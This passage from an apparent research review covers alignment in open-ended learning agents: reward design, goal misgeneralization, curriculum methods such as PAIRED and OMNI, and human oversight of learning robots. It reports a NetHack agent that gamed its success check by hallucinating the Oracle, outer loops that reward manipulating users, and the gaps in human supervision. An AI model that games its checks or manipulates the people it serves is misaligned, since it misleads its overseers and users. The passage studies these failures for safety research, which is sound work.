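The constants *α*₁ and *α*₂ set how much each reward counts. The agent trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games, on a task where no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mould, then looked for another monster, which it avoided attacking. While the agent was hallucinating, monsters looked like other characters to it. The program that checked the task recorded a success if one of them looked like the Oracle.

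An agent trained only on the task reward never found this trick. The intrinsic reward did not encourage the trick, but it taught the agent to survive long enough to discover it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where combining two rewards can lead to misaligned behaviour even though each leads to acceptable behaviour on its own. Checking the intrinsic reward by itself would not have revealed the problem. When they changed the task so that a hallucinated Oracle no longer counted, the agent still performed well, though it succeeded less often.

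The wording of the instructions to Llama 2 also mattered. When the prompt was reworded with nearly the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. In other experiments, a single added sentence changed the agent's behavior. Asking for a preference for combat made it kill 150% more monsters, and asking for gold made it collect 106% more. Although people could steer the agent this easily, they could not have predicted from the wording whether it would cheat.

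### Fitness rewards as a means of control

A fitness reward gives people real influence over the kind of learner they get, but it selects for outcomes and is much weaker at specifying how the learner should achieve them. Krueger and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of learning algorithm is part of the specification. Their honest and manipulative learners had the same loss, and manipulation became common only when they added an outer loop.

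This is a particular problem for the design by Dupoux and colleagues. Because the outer loop scores a whole lifetime, it can favour early exploration that helps later, as with the agents that opened empty boxes, but it also favours any early manipulation that raises the score before the lifetime ends. For example, it would reward a household robot for teaching its owners to ask for only the easy chores, if doing so raised the robot's score. Shortening the scoring period would remove some of these incentives, but also much of the benefit of learning.

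Designers could add a penalty for manipulation to the fitness reward, but they would first need a way to recognise manipulation. A penalty for any change in what people want would also discourage legitimate changes, such as those that follow from a good argument. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the system's incentive to change what people want, which leaves people free to change their minds for other reasons.

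Another option is to inspect the behaviour of the learners that the outer loop produces, because their scores may not show how it has changed them. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), an outer loop shaped networks that then had to learn to balance a pole. They balanced it no better than untrained networks did, but in random situations they acted much like a network trained by evolution alone. Their distance from the evolved network was 0.04, compared with 0.41 from an untrained one, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions of behaviour and 1 means no overlap.

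Examining the evolved reward would help more, as it did for Singh and colleagues, as long as the reward still drives most of the learning. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that it may gradually stop doing so. A mutation that lets other information influence learning will spread if it makes learning more efficient, and over many generations the learner comes to depend less on explicit reward. Inspectors would then have to understand the whole learning process.

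Rewards can also change during a learner's life. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated a population that updated its rewards as it learned and gave up a harmful behaviour that had initially been rewarding. Such updates might correct an outdated drive much faster than selection across generations could. They would also give designers even less control over the reward, because one they had approved at the start could later change.

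All these worlds are far simpler than a home or an office, and it is unclear how the results would change with scale. More varied environments might eliminate tricks that work in only one place, or they might give learners more tricks to find. Two of the experiments give some reason for concern about more capable learners, since only the more accurate recommenders exploited the outer loop's incentive and only the NetHack agent with better survival skills found the hallucinogen. However, neither experiment varied capability independently of other factors.

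Researchers could plant a known opportunity for manipulation in some of the simulated environments and evolve learners of several sizes under the same fitness reward. They could then count how many learners of each size exploited it, and move the learners that didn't to environments with a different opportunity to see whether they also left that one unexploited.

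## Simulation experiments with constrained environments and curricula

A fitness reward does not specify how a system should earn it, but designers can rule out some methods in advance by restricting the training environment. For example, a household robot that chooses its own practice tasks in a simulated bungalow will never train on stairs.

### Limits on actions, states and tasks

A limit on actions removes things the learner can do. For example, designers might give the robot no command for lighting the stove. A limit on states keeps the learner out of certain situations, whichever actions would lead there. For instance, a program might override any movement towards the top step. A limit on tasks restricts what the learner can practise, for example by limiting which homes it trains in or which chores are available.

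Limits on actions are the easiest to enforce, and they can speed up learning. A learner with six actions has about 60 million possible sequences of ten steps (6^10), and removing one action leaves about 10 million. Dupoux and colleagues describe a common view that infants benefit from such limits, because they are short-sighted at first and their muscles tend to move in groups, which leaves them less to explore. But actions that are harmless separately can do harm together. For example, a robot that cannot light the stove can still put a plastic bowl on one that is already hot.

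A limit on states rules out harmful states directly, but somebody has to work out which actions lead to them. This is easy when the hazard is a staircase in a known position and hard when it is a stack of plates that might fall. A limit on tasks does not block any actions, so it gives little protection against accidents, but it strongly affects what the learner ends up pursuing.

Each kind of limit can lower the best score the learner could ever reach:

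cost of a limit = best score without it − best score with it

The best possible robot might score 1 in a two-storey house but 0.8 if it had to stay downstairs, because some of the laundry is upstairs. Keeping it downstairs lowers the highest achievable score by 0.2, however well the robot learns.

### PAIRED and the measurement of regret

Even a limited world can have more versions than anyone could build by hand. A grid of 13 × 13 squares, each either open or blocked, has more than 10^50 layouts. In automatic environment design, people supply the building blocks, and one algorithm arranges them into levels, or versions of the world such as mazes, for training another algorithm.

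Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, compared ways of choosing the levels. Random choice, known as domain randomization, seldom produces anything as structured as a corridor. Choosing the levels on which the learner scores worst produces mazes with no route to the goal. They proposed choosing levels by regret:

regret = best achievable score − learner's score

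A maze with no route has zero regret, because nothing could solve it. So does a maze that the learner has already mastered.

The best achievable score is usually unknown. Their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second learner, called the antagonist. The learner that people actually want to train is the protagonist, and a third network, the adversary, designs the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

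1. The adversary places the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score. The result is the estimated regret.
4. The adversary and the antagonist update to increase the regret, and the protagonist updates to reduce it.

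Suppose the adversary has produced these four mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist's best score | Protagonist's average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One short detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long winding route | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Faster solutions score higher, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist has learned the short detour, that maze gives no reward, and the adversary has to find a harder one.

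Dennis and colleagues proved that if neither the protagonist nor the adversary and antagonist together can do any better against the other side, the protagonist's behaviour has the lowest possible worst-case regret, known as minimax regret. Training may never reach this balance. On mazes designed by hand to be difficult, protagonists trained with PAIRED solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. Agents trained on the worst-scoring levels solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random levels solved neither. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later reported changes to PAIRED's training that brought its performance close to that of newer methods.

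Users of PAIRED choose the building blocks and the score, but not the individual mazes. The antagonist is a weak point because if it shares one of the protagonist's bad habits, the estimated regret for that habit is zero and the adversary gets no reward for exposing it.

### When a proxy passes in training

Researchers first developed these methods to make agents more skilful. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* whether the methods also affect which goal an agent learns. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a proxy that happened to match the intended goal during training. This can happen even when the designers' reward is correct.

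In one of the study's simulated worlds, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top left corner, so the proxy goal of going to the corner earns as much reward as going to the cheese. A level with the cheese elsewhere is a *distinguishing level*, because a mouse that pursues the proxy can fail there.

Suppose that 0.1% of training levels are distinguishing and, for simplicity, that the mouse always reaches its target. A mouse that seeks the cheese scores 1 on average. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores:

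0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

The agent's average score falls by 0.001 if it ignores the rare levels, but its regret on any one of those levels is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible.

Training never finds the perfect agent, so suppose it stops within 0.01 of the best result. If it maximises the average score, it could produce either a mouse that goes to the cheese or one that goes to the corner. If it minimises worst-case regret, it cannot produce the mouse that goes to the corner. That mouse scores 0 when people later put the cheese outside the corner every time.

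Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both halves of this in general. Let *α* be the share of distinguishing levels in training and *β* their share after deployment. Let *ε* be how far from the best result training may stop, and *C* an amount by which pursuing the proxy can fall short on every distinguishing level. With scores between 0 and 1:

- If *α* ≤ *ε*, some agent passes training on average score, pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and loses more than *βC* there.
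- Any agent whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of the minimum loses at most *ε* after deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

The second result follows because the average shortfall cannot exceed the largest, and an agent that can see the whole level could in principle have no regret. The first result shows only that a bad agent can pass, not how likely training is to produce one.

The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions, that the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on those levels. A designer who never considered cheese outside the corner might not have written a reward that handles it correctly.

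### Three grid worlds

The experiments used mazes on a 13 × 13 grid, with about a quarter of the squares blocked.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Usual levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
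| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the second world, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent the dish's position six times in its input and the cheese's position once, to bias it towards the proxy. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Then they tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

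The experiments compared domain randomization with two methods that choose levels by regret. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of up to 4,096 levels. It draws new levels from the random source, estimates the current agent's regret on each, keeps those with the highest regret, and trains the agent only on stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes small edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could turn one rare distinguishing level into many similar ones.

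Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable score. One version used the highest score the agent had ever reached on that level. The other used a program that solved each maze exactly, to simulate having a better estimate than most real tasks would allow.

When trained on random levels, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels, where the proxy and the intended goal diverge, made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. These agents did well on ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones, so they were capable but had learned the wrong goal. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at a 1% share of distinguishing levels. Those trained with ACCEL using exact regret were robust in all three worlds at every share above zero,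 down to one level in 100,000.

Longer training with random levels helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than those trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million. The regret-based methods, however, took about twice as long to run for the same number of steps, because they also had to try out candidate levels.

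ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than training on random levels in Keys and Chests. An agent seldom gets a high score by chance on a level with only three chests, so its best score so far can be a poor estimate of the best possible score. Suppose the agent could open three chests, has never opened more than one, and now opens one every time. Its true regret is 2, ignoring delays, but the estimate is 0 because its current score matches its best so far, and the level drops out of the store.

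Regret also worked better than difficulty as a criterion for selecting levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected for low scores instead, about 80% of the stored mazes in Cheese in the Corner were impossible to solve, compared with 18% of random ones. Agents trained this way did badly on every kind of level.

One objection to the conceptual argument is that a learner might choose inputs that correct its errors, and these results support it. Agents trained on levels chosen by an algorithm ended up closer to the intended goal than agents trained on a fixed random mix. However, the algorithm chose levels using regret, which is calculated from the reward people wrote, and most curious learners lack that advantage.

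### What limits on levels cost

Keeping a training world simple may remove the situations that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by changing which edits ACCEL could make to levels drawn from a random source that contained no distinguishing levels. The agents learned the proxy when the edits could not create any either. When an edit could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and the agents learned the intended goal.

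In another experiment, the cheese could leave the corner during training, but only within a small square around it. The mouse was then tested with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained on random levels scored poorly whatever the size of the square. The regret-based methods selected these restricted levels more often, and in some cases that was enough for the mouse to follow the cheese everywhere.

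The restriction in these experiments made the agents less aligned, while their performance on ordinary levels stayed high. A designer who looked only at that performance would conclude that the restriction did no harm. The drawback of context swapping was easier to see, because some news recommenders learned less well with it.

### Filtering tasks by human interest

A learner with endless tasks to choose from can spend its time on trivial ones. Rewarding learning progress does not prevent this, because an agent can keep improving at trivial variations, such as slightly different ways of arranging cutlery. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) adds a filter that uses a language model to predict what people would find interesting. Given the tasks the agent already does well, the model predicts which others would be worth learning next. The program then divides the chance of practising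 each task classified as boring by 1,000.

The OMNI experiments used Crafter, a two-dimensional game about gathering materials and making tools. The tasks included 15 that the researchers chose as interesting, 90 repetitive ones (such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood), and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time.

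| How the program chose tasks | Interesting or repetitive tasks learned, out of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The filter did almost as well as one that used the researchers' own list. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, the language model proposed tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. Agents learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when learning progress guided the choice among randomly generated tasks and none when the choice was random.

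Filtering tasks for interest gives people some influence over what a learner practises, but interesting tasks are not necessarily safe. In one kitchen example, the agent could find a knife and a potato but could not yet pick up an apple, and the model's suggested next task was to slice the potato with the knife. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to fail in some way once a system optimises against it, and suggest updating it with new human judgements.

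The successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), loosens the limit on tasks much further. A language model writes the program for each new training world, including its objects, its reward and a separate test of success. A second check discards worlds that are too similar to earlier ones. A simulated robot then trains in the new world, starting from what it learned in the most similar task it had completed. If the robot fails, the language model revises the world and the robot tries again.

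In one run, the system's robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. After they had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model designed a bridge with both. The researchers kept the robots to six commands, partly because simple controls need less training.

The system also judges its own success. When Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people whether the robots had completed their tasks, their answers matched the automatic test 72.7% of the time. Later tasks build on earlier ones that the system has marked as complete. If each judgement independently had a 72.7% chance of being right, a chain of three would all be right about 38% of the time.

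The physics simulator is the remaining boundary, since the system can write only worlds that run in it. Faldor and colleagues consider this a shortcoming and would like future versions to be able to download and modify simulators or write new ones, which would let the system create any world a computer can run. Designers who relied on the simulator to contain the learner would then lose that protection.

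### Hazards beyond the limits

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The second would probably make much less progress, but the first might also publish better ways of making weapons. The grid-world experiments suggest, however, that tighter control does not always reduce the risk.

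Designers also cannot list every hazard. Dennis and colleagues give this as a reason to automate the choice of levels, since even a robot picking objects out of a warehouse bin will meet more arrangements than anyone could write down. But an adversary can create hazards only by combining the building blocks it has, so if the simulation contains no liquids, no level will teach the robot about a wet floor. The regret guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary could have built.

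The minimax regret guarantee is weaker still when an agent cannot see all the relevant information. If the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one, guessing gives an expected regret of 0.5, and no strategy has a lower worst case. An agent could then have a regret of 0.5 on other, solvable levels and still meet the minimax standard. According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, the adversary then offers only levels on which regret cannot fall further, and learning stagnates even if the agent could improve on other levels. The paper proposes a stricter standard to fix this. A household robot would face the same problem constantly because it cannot see into closed cupboards.

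Behaviour can also fail to carry over from one permitted level to another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mouse agents in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different places. Agents trained with better methods reliably got the cheese in more of these places, but some agents had places where they did not. Faldor and colleagues note that changing only the colours of a world may make a trained robot perform worse.

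Limits on a system's actions and states protect people only while they are in force and only if the environment is closed, and some real test environments have not been. For example, a robot trained without stairs has learned nothing about avoiding them, so if its owner lives in a two-storey house, it will explore stairs for the first time there.

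## Robot and simulation experiments with human guidance

A household robot that never encountered stairs in training can still avoid them if its owner tells it to. Human guidance can cover hazards and preferences that designers left out of the training environment, if the robot interprets the guidance correctly and people have time to give it.

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, call the task facing an open-ended learning robot the *autonomy-alignment problem*. The robot must pursue what people want, avoid what they forbid, and still use its freedom to learn things nobody specified. If it follows only its curiosity, it might search a visitor's bag, break something fragile or enter a room that is off limits. It might also spend most of its time on skills nobody needs. Limiting the robot to learning what its owner asks for would avoid these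 problems, but it could not then prepare for requests the owner has yet to think of.

### Purposes, needs and missions

Baldassarre and colleagues propose a framework in which a *purpose* is something a designer or user wants from the robot, described without reference to a particular place. A purpose that designers build into the robot, such as keeping the battery charged, is a *need*, and one that the robot learns from its user is a *mission*. To act on either, the robot has to work out its *goals*, the states of its actual surroundings that would satisfy the need or mission. A mission to keep someone company might mean standing beside an armchair in one home and following a gardener around in another.

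Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot that has a need to charge its battery and a mission to visit a person during the day. It values a situation by this formula:

total utility = sum over purposes of (priority × utility)

Utility measures how well the situation satisfies one purpose, and priority sets how much that purpose counts against the others. The designers fixed the priority of charging at 2, and the user gives visiting a priority of 10. The robot then visits all day and risks running out of battery. At night it mostly charges, but it sometimes disturbs the sleeping person. The user therefore lowers the priority of visiting to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. The robot then interrupts its daytime visits when it has to charge and stays away at night.

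Suppose a daytime visit has a utility of 1, while the utility of charging rises from 0 with a full battery to 4 with a nearly empty one. The totals are then:

| | Visiting by day | Charging when nearly empty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 × 1 = 10 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| After the change | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Before the change, visiting always wins. Afterwards, the robot goes to charge once the utility of charging passes 2.5.

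Baldassarre and colleagues divide the autonomy-alignment problem into four parts, all of which this robot faces:

- Alignment: its mission has to match what the user wants.
- Arbitration: it has to choose between visiting and charging when it cannot do both.
- Grounding: it has to work out what counts as a visit in this particular home.
- Competence: it has to learn how to get to the person, which may include learning to open doors.

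Each way of achieving alignment has a weakness. Designers who build in a purpose may describe it wrongly. A user who states a mission in words relies on ambiguous language. A user who approves or rejects examples spends time on each one, and the robot still has to generalise from a few cases.

For arbitration, designers can rank purposes strictly, so that safety always comes first, or let the robot choose by probability:

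*P*(purpose) = *e*^(*β* × priority × utility) / sum of the same term for all purposes

With this rule, a prohibition never reduces the probability of an action to zero. Suppose *β* is 1, disturbing the sleeper has a total of 5 × (−1) = −5, and charging has a total of 2. The robot still disturbs the sleeper about once in 1,100 choices. An owner could accept that rate for disturbed sleep but not for injuries, so a strict ranking suits serious prohibitions better.

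### Focusing exploration with a spoken purpose

Users often want a robot to learn a whole class of tasks before they know which ones they will ask for. Suppose there are four ways to arrange some fruit, and a robot succeeds at them 90%, 60%, 30% and 0% of the time. A user who would accept any arrangement can get a 90% success rate, but one who is equally likely to ask for each of the four gets 45% on average.

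Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested whether naming the class in advance helps a robot to learn it. They call their method purpose-directed open-ended learning. A simulated robot arm stood on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. The user's spoken purpose was to learn to manipulate either blue objects or green ones. A program turned the speech into text, an object detector listed what was on the table, and a language model picked out the relevant objects. The arm started near one of these and then explored for a reward with three equally weighted parts:

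*r* = *r*(novelty) + *r*(near) + *r*(lifted)

The novelty reward measured how much several models disagreed about what would happen next. Of the other two rewards, one was 1 when the gripper was within 15 cm of a relevant object, and the other was 1 when the gripper raised that object by at least 5 cm. A cube becomes less novel as the models learn to predict it, but the other two rewards remain available for relevant cubes.

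Cartoni and colleagues then gave the robot 24 goals as pictures. Six were arm postures, two involved reaching a cube, eight involved pushing one, and eight involved putting one in a box. For comparison, they used LEXA, which explores only for novelty, and ALAN\*, their reconstruction of a method whose code was unavailable. ALAN\* starts the gripper near objects and rewards changes in the surroundings.

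The purpose-directed robot did better than both other methods with the cube that matched its purpose. It learned to put that cube in a box, which the other methods did not begin to learn. It did somewhat worse on tasks unrelated to its purpose, and all the methods did about equally well on postures.

Most conditions had only three training runs, although LEXA had nine. If two methods are equally good, all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other by luck one time in 20. With three runs against nine, this happens one time in 220, so the comparison with LEXA can provide stronger evidence than the comparison with ALAN\*. Learning to lift for the reward gave the robot part of the skill it needed to put a cube in a box. Some of the advantage on that task may therefore come from a well-chosen reward and would not carry over to tasks that involve no lifting. However, the robot also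 improved at pushing, which had no reward of its own.

The experiment mainly addresses wasted effort. The red cube was irrelevant to both purposes, but nobody had forbidden the robot to touch it, so the results don't show whether a spoken purpose can keep a robot away from something. The purposes were also based on colour, which left the language model little room to misinterpret them.

This user gave one instruction before training and no feedback afterwards. If the language model had chosen the wrong cube, the robot would have spent all of its training on that cube. Interactive oversight would give people a chance to notice and correct such a mistake during training.

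### Teachable agents that set their own goals

Children learn by direct instruction, by free play, and by guided play, in which an adult occasionally steps in to make the child's own exploration more fruitful. Many education researchers consider guided play the most effective of the three, but Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that AI research had no real counterpart to it. Agents that people could teach usually had no goals of their own, and agents that set their own goals usually could not learn from a teacher. The paper lists 19 properties that a teachable agent and its tutoring would need, such as recognising when somebody is teaching, modelling what the tutor expects, and letting the tutor see what the agent has understood. None of the agents reviewed in the paper had all 19.

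The IMAGINE agent explores a simulated playground while a program acting as a tutor describes some of what the agent does, for example that it has grasped a red rose. The agent turns each description into a goal to practise, and it recombines the words to make up goals that the tutor never mentioned. The tutor can therefore influence the agent by choosing what to describe, but does not control which new goals the agent makes up.

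*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) measured how much teaching an agent needs when it chooses what to practise. The simulated arm could arrange five blocks in about 70,000 ways. In most episodes, the agent practised arrangements it had already discovered. In the others, a tutor proposed an arrangement at the edge of what the agent knew. If the agent succeeded, the tutor proposed a new one a single block move away. The agent stored the pairs of proposals it failed on and practised them later without the tutor.

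Without a tutor, the agent never learned to build towers of four or five blocks. Tutoring in 0.1% of episodes made a significant difference, and 0.2%, or one episode in 500, was enough for the agent to master all 11 classes of arrangement in the test. Agents tutored in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than one tutored in every episode. At 0.2% tutoring, agents that could not practise failed proposals on their own did much worse. Letting the agent choose goals by learning progress did not replace the tutor.

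The tutor was a program with a complete map of the possible arrangements and a list of every one the agent had found. A person would have neither, and would probably need more episodes to get the same result. The tutor only suggested things to learn and never ruled anything out.

The agent always pursued the tutor's suggestions immediately. Sigaud and colleagues expect more realistic agents to weigh a tutor's goals against their own, which would make some agents easier to teach than others. This arbitration problem matters for controllability because an agent that can set aside a suggestion might also set aside a prohibition.

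### Ranking what an agent has done

Real people guided exploration in an experiment by Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*. A person looks at two situations that the agent has reached and chooses the one closer to the goal. From these answers, a network learns to estimate the distance *f* between any situation *s* and the goal. The agent picks a situation to return to, with a probability proportional to:

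*e*^(−*α* × *f*(*s*))

After returning to a situation, the agent explores at random from there. The constant *α* sets how much the agent relies on the estimate. If *α* is 1, the agent is about 7.4 times as likely to return to a situation at distance 1 as to one at distance 3. If *α* is 0, it is equally likely to return to any situation.

The agent learns its skills separately from this feedback. After each attempt, it treats the situations it reached as if they had been its goals and learns which actions led to them. A person's wrong answer can therefore misdirect the agent's exploration, but it does not teach the agent wrong actions. When Torne and colleagues added errors to simulated answers, the agent took longer to learn but still succeeded.

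The method needs very little feedback. For a task in a simulated kitchen, 109 non-experts in 13 countries made 2,678 comparisons. Thirty comparisons took less than two minutes on average, so the experiment used about three hours of human time. A real robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons over 20 hours, or one every nine minutes. Another robot learned a drawing task with 150 comparisons over 6 hours. Both had first trained on five demonstrations. Asking people less often reduced the number of comparisons needed but increased the practice needed.

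The protection against wrong answers also limits what people can control. People influence where the agent explores, but the agent learns to reach every situation it has visited, including ones people would not want. They also judge only which situation is closer to the goal, not whether the agent reached it acceptably.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, instead collect judgements of whole stretches of behaviour. Their agent has no assigned task and learns a varied set of skills. From time to time, a judge compares two clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A network learns a score from these choices, and the agent's reward becomes:

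*r* = *α* × *r*(human) + *r*(variety)

In one simulated room with four hazardous areas, the judge preferred clips in which the agent travelled far and avoided the hazards. After training, a second controller used the agent's skills to reach 1,000 randomly chosen places. This controller received no information about where the hazards were.

| How the agent learned its skills | Places reached | Average cost from hazards |
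|---|---|---|
| Variety alone | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Variety and preferences together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then variety | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Feedback during exploration reduced harm in a later task by 44%, with almost no loss of usefulness. Some harm remained, and one reason may be that the formula lowers the agent's reward for behavior people disapprove of but does not forbid it. Suppose a route through a hazard earns 3 for variety and −2 from the human score, which is multiplied by *α*. The total is +1 if *α* is 1, so the agent has an incentive to take the route, but −1 if *α* is 2. Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a version on many values of *α*, so that users could choose the balance between variety and human approval after training without giving more feedback.

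An agent trained with only 40 comparisons was no better aligned than one trained with none. Nearly all the judgements came from a program that knew where the hazards were. For the one test with human judgements, the researchers spent an hour making 1,400 comparisons themselves, and a model of their choices then supplied the judgements during training. The results were similar to those with the program. This suggests that the method can tolerate human inconsistency, but the judges knew the task well and did not have to react to new behaviour as it appeared.

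### Taking over from a robot

A person who takes over a robot's controls may be able to stop an accident, which ranking its behavior afterwards cannot do. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. The robot earned a reward only for completing the task, and an operator could override its movements at any time. When training did not treat the overrides as preferences, the robot went for quick contact and often moved sideways near the bell, which could tip the bell over. The proposed method treats each override as evidence that the operator's action was better than the one the robot had proposed. Robots trained this way behaved more steadily and needed substantially less intervention than those trained with earlier methods.

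The weight of a correction depends on the robot's current estimates:

weight = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*Q*(robot) − *Q*(human)))

Here *Q* is the robot's estimate of future reward after its own action or the operator's. The weight is 0.5 if the two estimates are equal, and it falls to 0.27 if the estimate for the robot's own action is higher by 1. This lets the robot rely less on clumsy corrections as it improves. But the reward covers only completing the task, so a correction that the operator made for safety can also lose weight because the riskier action works.

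*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examines when people take over from a learning robot and how well they do it. Eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They controlled it for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

Models of human supervisors often assume that people step in when the robot's current action is bad. In this experiment, the robot's actions were of nearly the same quality whether or not people stepped in. Recent progress was a better guide:

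progress = *V*(now) − *V*(*k* steps ago)

*V* measures how promising the robot's situation is for completing the task. People tended to take over when *V* had stopped rising or begun to fall.

This habit helps a robot that is stuck, but it could be a poor safeguard. Suppose one robot hesitates beside a glass while *V* stays at 0.4, and another almost knocks the glass over while *V* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A supervisor who responds only to progress would take over from the first robot and let the second continue. But Teegavarapu and colleagues did not measure danger, and people may react differently to a hazard they can see.

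The corrections were often worse than a fully trained robot's actions, and worse than human demonstrations of the same tasks. Supervisors could not see the robot's whole strategy, so they sometimes pushed it towards a different solution, such as grasping an object from the other side. This matters for agents such as Mentee, which is guaranteed only to eventually do as well as its mentor.

Because of these flaws, Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints about where to explore. Their robot earns a bonus *b* for each step under human control. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this would have a bad side effect, because value spreads back to earlier steps. With a bonus of 1 and a discount of 1% per step, the mistake that led to the takeover would gain 0.99, so the robot would learn to repeat it. They avoid this by keeping two estimates of value:

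- Task value = task reward + *γ* × next task value
- Guided value = task reward + *b* + *γ* × next task value

Here *γ* is the discount factor, 0.99 in this example. The robot chooses its actions by the guided value. The calculation always uses the task value for the next step, which contains no bonus, so the mistake does not increase the value. The method's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

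The study also gives a reason for caution about experiments with simulated supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by how well they worked with real people and with each of three kinds of simulated supervisor. The supervisor that responded to stalled progress produced the same ranking as people. Those that responded to bad actions or stepped in at random matched it less well. They had tuned the progress-based supervisor on human data, which makes the perfect match less impressive. Still, the experiments by Akakzia and colleagues and most of those by Hussonnois and colleagues relied on programs that nobody had checked against people in this way.

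### Attention, speed and coverage

Controlling a robot for one step in five and watching it for the other four takes nearly all of a person's attention. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this the "human bottleneck", because the supervisor's fatigue, delays and cost limit how long and how widely robots can train. The problem is greater for a learner with no final task. Sigaud and colleagues think it is too much to expect a tutor to monitor an agent and supply new tasks indefinitely.

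Some researchers hand part of the supervision to another AI system. The model in *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) detects when a robot's exploration has become unproductive and steers it back to a more promising situation. Compared with the best existing methods, it reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. In a later system, *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns alongside the robot and decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, though people can still take over for safety. This saves a lot of human work but leaves people with two changing systems to oversee. The original *UniIntervene* model looks for a lack of progress, so it may overlook the same fast but risky behaviour as human supervisors.

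People are also slow compared with the systems they supervise. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and its supervisor takes one second to react, the robot makes ten decisions before the correction arrives. A learner that practises in simulation at 100 times normal speed would make 1,000 decisions in that second. Having people compare clips afterwards removes the time pressure, but the agent acts unsupervised in the meantime. An agent that asks before it acts, as in the Oversight Game, could wait for an answer, but only when it recognises that it should ask.

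Feedback covers only what people see and recognise as a problem. If a harmful behaviour appears in one clip out of 1,000, a judge who makes 40 comparisons, and so sees 80 clips, has a 92% chance of never seeing it. Even with 1,400 comparisons, the chance is still 6%. Hussonnois and colleagues note that this is harder with agents that explore without a task, because they train for a long time and can behave in so many ways. The researchers think such agents will need better methods for deciding when to ask people for feedback and what to show them.

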